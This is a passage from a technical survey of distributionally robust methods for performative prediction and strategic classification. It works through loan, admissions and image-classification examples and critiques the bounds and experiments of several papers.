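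When the loss is piecewise linear in the data and convex and piecewise quadratic in $\theta$, each round is a conic program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. The revised NeurIPS version by Jia and colleagues extends the framework to three modelling paradigms, one of which the performative literature had not covered. It applies the framework to revenue management and portfolios as well as strategic classification.

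### Charging the adversary for each move

Jia and colleagues assume that the learner can solve each round exactly. Wang, Wang and Johansson, in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, also analyse a version that takes one gradient step per round. They drop the fixed radius and charge the adversary $\lambda$ times the squared distance it moves a data point, so a larger $\lambda$ means less robustness. The loss that results for an observed point $z$ is

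$$f(\theta,z) = \max_{z'}\ \big[\ell(z';\theta) - \lambda\,\|z'-z\|^2\big].$$

The analysis assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in $\theta$, that the data stays within a bounded convex set, and that the expression in brackets is strongly concave in $z'$. A large enough $\lambda$ ensures this concavity, which gives each observed point a single worst-case counterpart.

In full retraining, the learner computes the worst-case points for its current classifier, holds them fixed and finds the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on them. This is easier than Jia and colleagues' update, in which the adversary reacts to every candidate $\theta$, but it can overshoot.

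In the forecasting example, ignoring the limits on the data, the adversary moves each point away from the current forecast until its distance is $2\lambda/(2\lambda-1)$ times as large. At $\lambda = 0.6$, this multiplies distances by 6. If the forecast is 0 and the data averages 1, the worst-case points average 6, so the next forecast is 6. The data then averages 4, which is 2 below the forecast, so the worst-case points average $-6$. The next forecast is therefore $-6$, and the one after that is 18. The correct answer is still 2, and an adversary that reacted to each candidate forecast would lead to the original sequence of 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

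Gradient steps avoid the overshooting because the learner moves only part of the way before the adversary reacts. With a step size of one sixth, they also give 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

The convergence theorems reflect this difference. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the adversary's problem. For a constant $\lambda$, full retraining multiplies the error in each round by at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{2\lambda\beta\zeta}{\mu} + \frac{\beta^2}{\mu}\right).$$

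The first term comes from the agents' response, and the second from the adversary's points, which also change with the classifier. Convergence therefore isn't guaranteed even when $\zeta = 0$, if the adversary is strong enough. For gradient steps, the theorem requires only that

$$\frac{2\lambda\beta\zeta}{\mu} < \gamma,$$

together with a small enough step size. In the forecasting example with $\lambda = 1.5$, the factor for full retraining is at most $1.25$, which guarantees nothing, while the gradient condition holds because $0.75$ is below 1. Both versions in fact converge there, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. As $\lambda$ grows, the factor for full retraining approaches the $\zeta\beta/\gamma$ of Perdomo and colleagues.

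A computer may find the worst-case points only approximately. If each is within $\tau$ of the exact one, the final distance between the fully retrained model and the stable point is at most $\beta\tau/\gamma$ divided by one minus the factor above. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, a factor of $0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this distance is at most $0.02$.

Wang and colleagues also allow $\lambda$ to depend on the classifier, which reduces the available curvature. If $H$ bounds how sharply $\lambda(\theta)$ curves and $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible data points, $\gamma$ falls by $HD^2$ and must remain positive. In one simulation they set $\lambda(\theta) = 30 + 0.1\,\|\theta\|^2$, which penalizes the adversary more when the weights are large. To cover a misjudged response strength, the learner needs a smaller penalty when the weights are large, because the error that the misjudgment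 causes in the data grows with the weights.

Their bound on the distance between the robust stable point and the robust optimum is $2\zeta L_f/\gamma$, where $L_f$ limits how fast $f$ changes as the observed data moves. The risk gap is at most $2(\zeta L_f)^2/\gamma$. But their formula for $L_f$ gives values that are much too large when $\lambda$ is large. For example, it gives $L_f = 121$ when the loss is linear in the data with a slope of at most 1, $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 30$.

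When $\lambda$ is constant, $L_f = L$ is enough, where $L$ is the limit for the original loss. The adversary stops moving a point when the penalty for moving it slightly farther reaches the loss gained by doing so, so $2\lambda$ times the distance moved is at most $L$. This product is also the rate at which $f$ changes with the observed point. In the example, the constant is 1 instead of 121, and the distance bound becomes $2\zeta L/\gamma$, the same as without an adversary.

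### How many deployments retraining needs

The theorems of Jia, Wang and their colleagues treat the reference data as a fixed function of the classifier. This assumption fits a simulation in which the same agents respond every time. A lender that sees new applicants each round gets a different sample even if it redeploys the same classifier, so its retraining never settles completely. In the forecasting example, if the data has a standard deviation of 1 and each round has 100 new observations, the forecasts keep fluctuating around 2 with a standard deviation of about $0.12$.

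People may also need time to react. Chen and Hanasusanto study settings where each decision shapes the population that the decision-maker faces next. Suppose the quantity in the forecasting example moves only halfway to its new average before the analyst collects data. Retraining still converges to 2, but each round multiplies the error by $0.75$ instead of $0.5$. The analyst then needs 19 rounds instead of 8 to reduce an error of 2 to $0.01$, which at one round per quarter takes nearly five years instead of two.

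Finding the optimum requires either a slow model-free search or a model of the feedback. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* shows that even a somewhat incorrect model can do far better than a model-free search, so a learner with a reasonable model of its agents has an alternative to retraining.

### What the learner loses by not anticipating the response

Wang and colleagues call the gap between the stable point and the optimum irreducible and independent of the algorithm. This is true of any algorithm that ends at a stable point, but a learner that anticipates the response can avoid the gap.

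The gap can be large in strategic classification. In the earlier example with agents at $1$ and $-1$, only the negative agent responds, with $\zeta = 0.5$. The performative optimum, $\theta \approx 1.47$, classifies both agents correctly. At the stable point, $\theta \approx 2.31$, the negative agent moves to about $0.15$, the learner accepts both agents, and the average logistic loss is $0.49$ instead of $0.36$.

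Ordinary retraining does not converge even to this poor classifier, because near it each round multiplies the error by almost 4. If the learner deploys the optimum, the negative agent is still below zero in the resulting data. A larger weight then always seems better, so the learner retrains to the largest weight allowed.

Robust retraining does much better here. With the squared penalty of Jia and colleagues and $\delta = 0.05$, the classifiers starting from 0 are $1.63$, $1.39$, $1.50$ and $1.46$, and they converge to about $1.47$, the performative optimum. The theorem does not guarantee this convergence, because the penalty's curvature is only $0.1$ and $\zeta\beta$ is at least $0.125$. (Half of the agents respond, so the distribution as a whole moves by only $0.25$ per unit of weight.)

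A larger weight makes the negative agent manipulate more, which raises the learner's loss. Retraining leaves out this extra loss, so it chooses weights that are too large. The squared penalty corrects this by discouraging large weights, and at $\delta \approx 0.05$ its effect equals that of the omitted loss. An ordinary norm penalty with $\delta \approx 0.148$ has the same stable point, but near that point each round reduces the error by only about 8 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the squared penalty.

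When agents' responses help the learner, penalizing the weights adds to the error from ignoring those responses. In the small example with $\zeta = 0.75$, larger weights bring the data closer to what the learner wants. Retraining already moves toward weights that are too small, and the penalty makes them even smaller. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* mentions both anticipating a shift and making the model robust to it, but in this example only anticipation lets the learner gain from the agents' response.

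Even when a penalty helps, the radius that gives the best stable point depends on how strongly the agents respond, which the learner wanted to avoid estimating. The learner could retrain to convergence with several radii and compare the losses observed at the resulting stable points. This requires no model of the agents, but each radius needs its own series of deployments.

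## Uncertainty about agents' costs instead of their data

A Wasserstein or KL ball limits how far the data distribution may lie from a predicted one, regardless of why they differ. It therefore includes distributions that no group of agents would choose to produce, such as one in which applicants lower their own scores. The learner can instead be uncertain about what agents want or what manipulation costs them. It lists the costs it considers possible, works out how agents would respond under each, and trains against the worst of the resulting distributions.

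### A cost set inside a Wasserstein ball

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more would repay a loan. The lender accepts anyone who submits a score of at least 6.5. Applicants care only about the decision, so each submits either their true score or exactly 6.5. An applicant's reach is the most they will add to their true score to get a loan. The lender believes that all applicants have the same reach, somewhere between 1 and 2.

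If the reach is 1.5, everyone from 5 upward gets a loan and the lender makes no mistakes. If it is 1, applicants between 5 and 5.5 would repay but cannot get to the cutoff. If it is 2, applicants between 4.5 and 5 get loans and default. The lender is wrong about 5 per cent of applicants in each of the last two cases, and about no more than that for any reach between 1 and 2.

Suppose a Wasserstein ball is centred on the distribution predicted for a reach of 1.5 and is just large enough to contain the others. Its radius is 0.0875, because at a reach of 2 another 5 per cent of applicants move by 1.75 on average. Even if the adversary cannot change labels, the worst-case error in this ball is about 28 per cent. In the predicted distribution, 15 per cent of applicants are exactly at the cutoff, and the adversary can push them just below it using almost none of its budget. The rest of the budget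 is enough to pull down everyone within 1.32 points above the cutoff, another 13 per cent. In this worst case, all of these applicants have made themselves look worse, even though they want the loan and would repay it.

### The damage from one wrong cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study cost uncertainty for a learner that deploys a classifier only once and cannot experiment first. If the learner knows the cost exactly, it can raise the cutoff, as the school did with its book requirement, and gaming need not reduce accuracy.

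A small error in the cost can undo this completely. Suppose all unqualified applicants are at 5, all qualified ones are at 5.1, and the lender believes the reach is 1.5. It will then set a cutoff between 6.5 and 6.6 to separate the two groups. If the true reach is 1.7, the lender accepts everyone, and if it is 1.3, it rejects everyone. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's general theorem uses the same construction, with a gap between the classes smaller than the error in the predicted movement. (The last clause of the printed theorem has the wrong cost function, but the proof has the right one.) Deliberately assuming low costs isn't safe either, because a learner that overestimates the reach sets the cutoff too high and turns away qualified people.

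Because that population is contrived, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a more natural one. Two equally common classes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres lie at a distance $m$ on either side of the origin. If the learner misjudges how far agents can move toward acceptance by $e$, its error rate rises by

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

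where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $m = 2\sigma$, the best possible accuracy is 97.7 per cent. Misjudging the movement by one standard deviation lowers it by 5.7 percentage points, and misjudging it by two lowers it by 22.7.

Errors in estimating a feature's cost weight $w$ matter most when the weight is small. In this model, each unit of movement costs an agent $\sqrt{w}$, so if acceptance is worth 1, the agent's reach is $1/\sqrt{w}$. Overestimating a weight of 0.01 by 0.01 reduces the predicted reach from 10 to about 7.1, while the same error in a weight of 1 reduces it by only half a per cent.

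### Training against a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give each feature a range of possible cost weights and call the resulting set of cost functions $\mathcal{C}$. With $r_c(\theta)$ for the largest worthwhile score increase under cost $c$, and the penalty that keeps the hinge loss convex, the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\ 1-y_i(\langle x_i,\theta\rangle + r_c(\theta))\} + \frac{n_+}{n}\,r_c(\theta)\right\},$$

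where $n_+$ is again the number of positive agents and the score includes an intercept.

For a given classifier, the cost function affects the losses only through $r_c(\theta)$, so the adversary chooses one number from an interval, even with 50 features. A larger $r_c$ raises the losses of negative agents and lowers those of positive agents. Each loss is piecewise linear in $r_c$ with one bend, so the worst case must be at an end of the interval or at a bend. The algorithm sorts the agents by where their bends occur, checks these points in order, and takes a descent step in $\theta$ using the worst cost it finds.

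After $T$ steps, the worst-case objective is within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its minimum, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. For the usual Euclidean costs, this rate does not depend on the number of features. A version for data that arrives in batches replaces the range of costs with a finite list and gives each cost a weight that grows when the loss under that cost is high. It converges at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

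However, the penalty that makes the problem convex also makes the search over costs unnecessary. If $r_c$ rises by one unit, the average hinge loss falls by at most $n_+/n$, the share of positive agents, while the penalty rises by exactly $n_+/n$. The objective therefore never falls as $r_c$ grows, so the worst case is always the lowest cost weight for every feature. The learner would get the same classifier by training against that single cost function.

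This amounts to deliberately assuming low costs, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld themselves warn against. For the lender whose applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the method assumes a reach of 2 and sets the cutoff at 7. If the reach is actually 1, this cutoff rejects everyone between 5 and 6, an error of 10 per cent. The cutoff of 6.5 never has an error above 5 per cent. A smaller penalty would give more weight to high costs, but the problem might then no longer be convex.

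Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's paper is purely theoretical and leaves open how a learner should choose the range of costs. One way is to measure those costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gathered data on how people can manipulate individual features and built the estimated responses into a linear scoring rule. When people received information about the scoring rule, it outperformed standard rules by 13 per cent on average.

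### Actions the learner does not know about

A range of costs is useful only if the learner knows what actions agents can take. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) assumes that the learner knows only some of these actions. Each action has a cost and leads to a distribution of features. The agent receives a score minus the cost of its action, and the learner's payoff depends on the features that result.

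The learner still knows that the agent will never accept less than it could get from the known actions. The worst case therefore ranges over the feature distributions whose expected score is at least that high. Tang and colleagues prove that some linear scoring rule always has the best worst-case payoff. With a linear rule, the expected score depends only on the average features, so an agent that wants a high score must produce high enough averages. A nonlinear rule may let the agent score well without benefiting the learner.

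Their example is a teacher who wants students to pass an exam. Suppose studying gives an 80 per cent chance of passing the exam and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of doing the homework properly. Copying gives the same chance on the homework but none on the exam. If the grade is the better of the two marks, students who know only these options will study. But a student who finds a way to get perfect homework can ignore the exam, so the rule guarantees the teacher nothing.

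If the teacher adds the marks, studying earns 1.6 on average. Ignoring the cost of effort, any action that a student prefers must earn at least as much. Homework contributes at most 1, so the chance of passing the exam is at least 60 per cent. Grading the exam alone is also a linear rule, and it guarantees the full 80 per cent.

The result does not show that linear classifiers are the best defence against gaming. Tang and colleagues call a rule linear if the agent receives the score itself, as when a lender sets the interest rate by the score, which excludes rules that accept everyone above a cutoff. The learner's payoff also depends only on the features that agents end up with, whereas a classifier's accuracy depends on their labels too.

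Finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general, even when the learner knows every action. If the features can take only finitely many values, robustness adds at most a linear program. For features in an ellipsoid, Tang and colleagues use methods from distributionally robust optimisation, with an ambiguity set that fixes the agent's average score instead of limiting a distance.

### When today's rule changes tomorrow's costs

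A classifier can also change what manipulation costs. After American colleges made test scores optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh model this effect in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*. A university admits students in two rounds. It knows the first-round costs, and its first classifier $\theta$ determines the set $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ of costs that applicants may face in the second. It then observes the new costs and chooses a second classifier $\theta'$. With $R_c$ for the average hinge loss under cost $c$ and $c_0$ for the first-round cost, the problem is

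$$\min_\theta\left\{R_{c_0}(\theta) + \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}(\theta)}\ \min_{\theta'}\ R_c(\theta')\right\}.$$

Alhanouti and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants with two features, SAT score and number of extracurricular activities, drawn from published American statistics. Applicants counted as qualified if a weighted sum of the two, with 85 per cent of the weight on the SAT, was high enough, with some random errors near the boundary. In the model, a heavier weight on a feature in one round can make that feature easier to manipulate in the next. If both weights were zero in the first round, second-round applicants would raise their SAT score by at most 0.64 standard deviations, whereas with an SAT weight of 0.5 they might raise it by up to 1.6.

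The baseline classifier ignored this effect. The table gives averages per 100 applicants.

| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, two-stage method | 26.80 | 7.43 | 34.23 |
| Errors, baseline | 25.92 | 23.74 | 49.66 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate, two-stage method | 13.44 | 2.30 | 15.74 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate, baseline | 24.64 | 16.46 | 41.10 |
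| Qualified applicants who manipulate, two-stage method | 23.52 | 0.18 | 23.70 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate, baseline | 9.12 | 1.84 | 10.96 |

The two-stage method made 31 per cent fewer errors in total, though slightly more in the first round. But more than twice as many qualified applicants had to manipulate their features. In a test with ten features, the first-round increase was much larger, with 38.3 errors against 26.4, but the total was still lower, at 42.7 against 51.9.

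Both methods learn the second-round costs before choosing the second classifier. The gain therefore comes from raising the cost of manipulation, and its size depends on how strongly the weights affect future costs. Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers for this effect themselves and drew the second-round costs from the sets that their model predicts. The experiment does not test what happens if a university misjudges how the weights affect future costs.

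The amount of gaming the model predicts also depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing all the weights and the cutoff by ten changes no admission decision, but it shrinks the set of future costs and so reduces the predicted gaming. Real applicants would have no reason to react to this rescaling, so a university using the model should fix the scale of the weights first.

Solving the original problem by brute force took 4.88 hours with only two features. The practical method replaces some nonlinear terms with linear approximations and takes about 12 seconds, but its combined loss was 24.5 per cent above the optimum on average. The gap ranged from 8 to 44 per cent, depending on bounds that the user must supply.

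### Opponents with limited incentives

The same idea applies to image classifiers, where it has been tested more directly. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly so that the classifier makes a mistake, then trains the classifier on the altered images. This assumes that the opponent values every mistake equally. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that real opponents usually want particular mistakes. For example, someone who tampers with road signs gains more from some mistakes than from others.

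One method describes an opponent by the wrong labels it wants for each true label, and trains against the worst opponent in a set. If the set contains every possible opponent, the worst one wants every kind of mistake, and the method becomes adversarial training. In the experiments, opponents with limited incentives and those with unrestricted incentives could both change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so only their incentives differed.

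One set contains opponents who gain only from changing the kind of object, such as turning an animal into a vehicle. A single opponent who wants all such changes can represent the whole set, so the learner need not search through it. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

| Training | No attack | Attacks between animals and vehicles | Unrestricted attacks |
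|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against limited opponents | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing the incentives raised accuracy by 6.0 points against the expected opponents and by 5.3 points when nobody attacked, but lowered accuracy by 12.1 points when the opponents turned out to be unrestricted.

The gain from knowing opponents' incentives depends on how many attacks those incentives rule out. Against opponents who only cause mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat, the gain was only 2.9 points, and accuracy without attacks was slightly lower than under adversarial training. Unrestricted attacks mostly stay within a category anyway, so knowing that opponents will do so rules out few attacks. On CIFAR-100, about 95 per cent of possible mistakes cross between its 20 categories, and one of the two networks gained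 nothing from training against cross-category opponents.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested opponents who rank the labels and always want a higher one, like sellers who want their goods to look more valuable. Of the opponents tested, these are the most similar to the agents in strategic classification. When the rankings were drawn at random, ResNet18 reached 61.0 per cent accuracy against these opponents, compared with 58.5 per cent after adversarial training.

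A harsher test used an opponent who knows which mistakes the learner has ignored. A second network, VGG, was trained only against attacks between animals and vehicles. When the opponent attacked within each category instead, VGG's accuracy was 23.8 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent after adversarial training and almost zero after ordinary training. Defending against some mistakes gives partial protection against others, but much less than defending against all of them. As a hedge, Ehrenberg and colleagues sometimes trained against other, randomly chosen opponents. This helped when the assumed incentives were wrong, but it gave less protection than adversarial training against the worst possible opponent.

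### What a cost-based set leaves out

The lender's cost set has similar gaps. Suppose the reach is exactly 1.5, as predicted, but applicants mistakenly believe that the cutoff is 6.4. Those who manipulate stop at 6.4, and the lender rejects every qualified applicant whose true score is below 6.5. The error is 15 per cent, three times the worst case over the cost set. Such failures can also occur when applicants are perfectly rational. If a credit bureau changes its formula after they have responded, and every score falls by 0.05, the error is 15.5 per cent. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.0875 contains both distributions, so its bound of 28 per cent holds in both cases.

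Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give no guarantee for irrational agents or, in general, for a true cost outside the set, although they conjecture that performance falls gradually as the true cost moves away from the set. The guarantee for a deployed classifier still holds, even for a cost outside the set, if that cost allows the same largest score increase as some cost in the set.

When agents value the score itself, a learner can combine the two kinds of uncertainty set by putting a small Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around each response it considers possible. If label changes do not worsen the worst case, this adds $\delta\|\theta\|$ to the worst loss over the costs, and $\delta$ only has to cover errors unrelated to cost.

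In the earlier example with agents at $1$ and $-1$, the response strength $\zeta$ is between $0.1$ and $0.5$. The single ball that just covered this range had no extra radius for other errors. Assuming $\zeta = 0.5$ and adding a radius of $0.05$ for those errors gives a classifier with $\theta \approx 1.30$. Its loss is $0.260$ if $\zeta = 0.1$ and $0.366$ if $\zeta = 0.5$, both lower than the $0.296$ and $0.379$ of the classifier that used only the single ball.

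## How robust training compares with strategic classification in experiments

When data changes in response to a classifier, the learner has four main options besides the methods that use a set of costs. These options differ in what the learner must know beforehand, so one may perform best in an experiment only because the learner had better information.

| Method | What the learner must know | What it minimises | Guarantee |
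|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | Agents' costs and true features, or many rounds of responses | Average loss after agents respond | Lowest loss if the model of the agents is right |
| Min-max method | The same agents' responses to trial classifiers, plus $\delta$ and $\kappa$ | Worst-case loss in a Wasserstein ball around those responses | Upper bound on the loss if the ball contains the true distribution |
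| Robust performative optimisation | A predicted distribution map, plus $\delta$ | Worst-case loss in a KL ball around the prediction | The same upper bound, for the KL ball |
| Robust retraining | Data from each deployment, plus $\delta$ | Worst-case loss around the latest data | Convergence to a stable point if agents respond weakly enough |

### The min-max classifier against strategic logistic regression

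Maheshwari and colleagues compared their min-max classifier with one other method, a strategic logistic regression in the style of Dong and colleagues. The logistic regression used an assumed response strength of $\zeta = 0.05$, and the solver for the min-max classifier queried simulated agents who responded with the same strength. They then tested both classifiers on agents who responded more strongly. The radius was $\delta = 0.4$ and the penalty for a label change was $\kappa = 0.5$ throughout.

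"Distributionally robust learning from strategic data sources" compares robust training with strategic classification on three kinds of data. The synthetic sets had 500, 1,000 and 4,000 agents, each with ten standard normal features, and the label was the sign of a randomly drawn linear score plus a little noise. The credit set was a balanced sample of 2,000 records from Give Me Some Credit, a public Kaggle dataset that records whether borrowers defaulted. The third set came from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, with 2,000 balanced training records and 800 test records, and the task was to predict who would open a term deposit.

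On all of them, the min-max classifier's accuracy fell slowly as the agents' responses grew, while the other classifier's fell quickly. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that their method is significantly more robust.

The bank data is an odd choice for studying manipulation. If the label $-1$ marks customers who would turn the deposit down, they are the ones who manipulate, and it's hard to see why they would alter their data to look like likely buyers. For both real datasets, how much change a radius of $0.4$ allows also depends on how the features are scaled, which Maheshwari and colleagues do not report. If monthly income is in dollars, this radius allows almost no change to it.

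### What the accuracy measure rewards

The bigger problem is the measure. Accuracy usually means the share of correct decisions. Maheshwari and colleagues define it as the average of each agent's label times its score, which under quadratic costs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\langle b_i(\theta),\theta\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\langle x_i,\theta\rangle - \frac{n_-}{n}\,\zeta\,\|\theta_S\|^2,$$

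where $\theta_S$ contains the weights on the features that agents can manipulate and $n_-$ is the number of negative agents. Call this the signed score. The first term grows with the weights and the second with their square, so a classifier with smaller weights starts lower and declines more slowly, even if it ranks all the honest agents in exactly the same order. A classifier with zero weights never declines at all.

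The signed score would therefore decline more slowly for almost any method that shrinks the weights, as the robust objective does, whether or not its decisions are more robust.

For the synthetic data, we can estimate how strong this effect is. Suppose the weights point in the true direction and the five manipulable features carry half of their squared length. The average agent lies about $0.8$ from the boundary, so the signed score is roughly

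$$0.8\,\|\theta\| - 0.25\,\zeta\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The same assumptions determine the share of correct decisions. A negative agent is accepted if it starts within $\zeta\|\theta\|/2$ of the boundary, while positive agents, who do not move, remain correctly classified.

These formulas depend on the length of the weights. On a large sample, that length would be about 18 for ordinary logistic regression and about 6 for strategic logistic regression with $\zeta = 0.05$.

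With the stated radius and label-change parameter, the correct solution of the min-max problem on this data is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone the same score. Starting from $\theta = 0$, a small weight in the best direction lowers the average logistic loss by about $0.40$ per unit of weight, which is half the average distance from the boundary. Per unit of weight, the penalty raises the loss by $\delta = 0.4$ and the label changes the adversary can make raise it by a further $0.08$, so any nonzero weight increases the worst-case loss.

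The published curves presumably come from a classifier with nonzero weights. The misprinted first term in Theorem 5.3 could explain this, because it lowers the effective radius to about $0.15$, which gives the robust weights a length of about $0.7$.

### The missing baselines

To separate the contributions of the response model and the ambiguity set, we need four classifiers: one with both layers, one with neither, and one with each alone. Maheshwari and colleagues report only the classifier with both layers and the one with the response model alone. The table's results for the other two are calculated from the assumptions above and the effective radius of $0.15$. The shares of correct decisions exclude the few labels that noise has flipped.

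| Training | Length of $\theta$ | Signed score, $\zeta = 0.05$ | Signed score, $\zeta = 1$ | Correct, $\zeta = 0.05$ | Correct, $\zeta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 18 | 10.3 | −66.6 | 83% | 50% |
| Response model only | 6 | 4.3 | −4.2 | 94% | 50% |
| Ambiguity set only | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 99% | 86% |
| Both layers | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 99% | 86% |

At $\zeta = 0.05$, ranking the methods by signed score nearly reverses their ranking by correct decisions. Ordinary logistic regression has the highest signed score but makes the most mistakes.

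The robust classifiers are much more accurate by the usual definition of accuracy, but the last two rows are almost identical. Once the ambiguity set has shrunk the weights, a response strength of $0.05$ moves the data so little that modelling the response hardly changes the results. Plain logistic regression with a penalty of about $0.23\,\|\theta\|$ would give the results in the third row without a model of the agents or a min-max solver.

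The win also depends on agents valuing the score itself, as they do in this simulation. Smaller weights then reduce manipulation, so a learner judged only on the share of correct decisions should make the weights as close to zero as possible. But shrinking all the weights has no effect on agents who value only the decision, as loan applicants usually do.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Maheshwari and colleagues make. The narrower claim is that strategic logistic regression without a penalty produces large weights, which are dangerous when agents respond more strongly than expected. The results don't show that the min-max formulation does better than an ordinary penalty, or that modelling the agents' response improves a robust learner.

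### Misjudging the response strength on credit records

Xue and Sun chose a more useful baseline, an ordinary performative optimum that relies on the same predicted responses as their robust one, so any difference between the two comes from the KL ball. The learner scored borrowers on three features they could manipulate and six they could not, and it assumed a response strength of $0.5$ whatever the true strength was. Xue and Sun ran 30 trials of the test.

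The ordinary optimum had lower performative risk when the true strength was close to $0.5$, and the robust classifiers did better when the learner had badly misjudged that strength. A crossover like this has to occur, because when the learner's prediction is exactly right, the ordinary optimum is by definition the best classifier available, apart from sampling error.

The direction of the error matters too. Take the two agents at $1$ and $-1$ again, of whom only the negative one responds. A learner that assumes $\zeta = 0.5$ chooses $\theta \approx 1.47$ without robustness and $\theta \approx 1.12$ with a Wasserstein radius of $0.1$. Their average losses are:

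| True $\zeta$ | Ordinary, $\theta \approx 1.47$ | Robust, $\theta \approx 1.12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0.282 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

The ordinary classifier outperforms the robust one whenever the true manipulation strength is below about $0.58$. When agents manipulate less than expected, the ordinary classifier is already too cautious, and the robust one is even more so. Comparing worst cases over a range such as 0 to 1 hides this, because the worst case depends only on the upper end of the range. In this example, a lender that thinks it has probably overestimated gaming should prefer the ordinary classifier.

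### A response that past deployments reveal only in part

Xue and Sun also tested a response map that the learner can identify only in part, as when the lender has varied the weight on income but never the weight on savings. The learner has to guess the untested part. Again, the ordinary optimum works better if the guess is close to the truth, and the KL ball helps if the guess is far off.

A KL ball is imprecise here, though, because it doesn't depend on which weights the learner has already tried. Training against it therefore lowers the weight on income too, even though the learner knows how applicants respond to that weight.

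In a small example of this drawback, two features each have standard deviation 1 and mean $1 - \zeta_j\theta_j$, and the loss is $-\langle z,\theta\rangle + \|\theta\|^2/2$. The learner knows that $\zeta_1 = 0.5$ and guesses that $\zeta_2 = 0.5$. The ordinary optimum sets both weights to $0.5$, for a risk of $-0.50$. A KL radius of $0.02$ lets the adversary shift the mean by $0.2$ in any direction, and the robust learner sets both weights to about $0.43$. A third learner lets the adversary shift only the second feature, also by $0.2$, and chooses weights of $0.5$ and $0.4$.

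| | Risk if $\zeta_2 = 0.5$ | Risk if $\zeta_2 = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| KL ball | −0.49 | −0.31 |
| Shifts in the second feature only | −0.49 | −0.33 |

The last two classifiers lose the same amount of performance if the guess was right, but the one designed to guard against the untested response offers more protection if the guess was wrong. A learner with a record of its past deployments can identify the responses it has never observed and shape the ambiguity set to account for them.

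### Retraining on 200 credit records

Jia and colleagues compared robust retraining with the same retraining without robustness, using a balanced subset of the Give Me Some Credit dataset. They trained on 200 records, tested on about 3,600, ran 50 rounds of retraining, and repeated the procedure 50 times. Robust retraining had little advantage at small response strengths, but it consistently did better on the test data at large ones. It also converged in fewer rounds, although both methods diverged when the response was strong enough.

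Robustness here amounts to a squared penalty on the weights, so the comparison is between retraining with and without that penalty. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* takes its objective for the same credit data from Perdomo and colleagues, and that objective already includes a squared penalty as part of the ordinary loss. By that standard, the robust learner of Jia and colleagues is the usual baseline with a different coefficient.

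The gain may have arisen because the rival method was still switching between classifiers after 50 rounds, since nothing guarantees that retraining with an unpenalised logistic loss converges. Jia and colleagues attribute the gain to better resistance to distribution shift, which is compatible with this explanation because the shift here is the one that each new classifier causes. The penalty might also prevent overfitting, a real danger with 200 records, but overfitting would hurt the rival at every response strength, and the gain was small when agents hardly responded.

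Their simulated applicants also respond in an unusually harmless way. A high score means a high predicted risk of default, and all applicants, including those who would repay, change their manipulable features by $-\zeta\theta_S$. Every score therefore falls by the same amount, $\zeta\|\theta_S\|^2$, and a lender that lowers its cutoff by this amount makes the same decisions as before anyone responded. Changing the cutoff could not undo the response of Maheshwari and colleagues' agents, because only the negative ones move and they end up mixed in with the positive ones.

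Retraining would find the new cutoff by itself. If the classifier has an intercept that the learner does not penalise, retraining on the shifted data changes only the intercept. Applicants then respond exactly as they did before, so the next round changes nothing, and the process ends after two rounds at any response strength. Slow convergence or divergence can arise only from details of the simulation that have little to do with gaming: a missing or restrained intercept, a solver that stops short of the minimum, or a new sample in each round.

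The NeurIPS version by Jia and colleagues reports significant gains over state-of-the-art baselines in strategic classification, revenue management and portfolio selection. The last two matter because prices and large trades shift the data differently from applicants who all move by the same vector.

### Accuracy before and after deployment

Wang and colleagues used the same credit data and the same uniform response, with three manipulable features. They varied the response strength from 0 to 80 and compared Wasserstein-robust retraining, a KL version and ordinary empirical risk minimisation. They trained each classifier on perturbed data and measured its test accuracy before and after applicants adapted to it.

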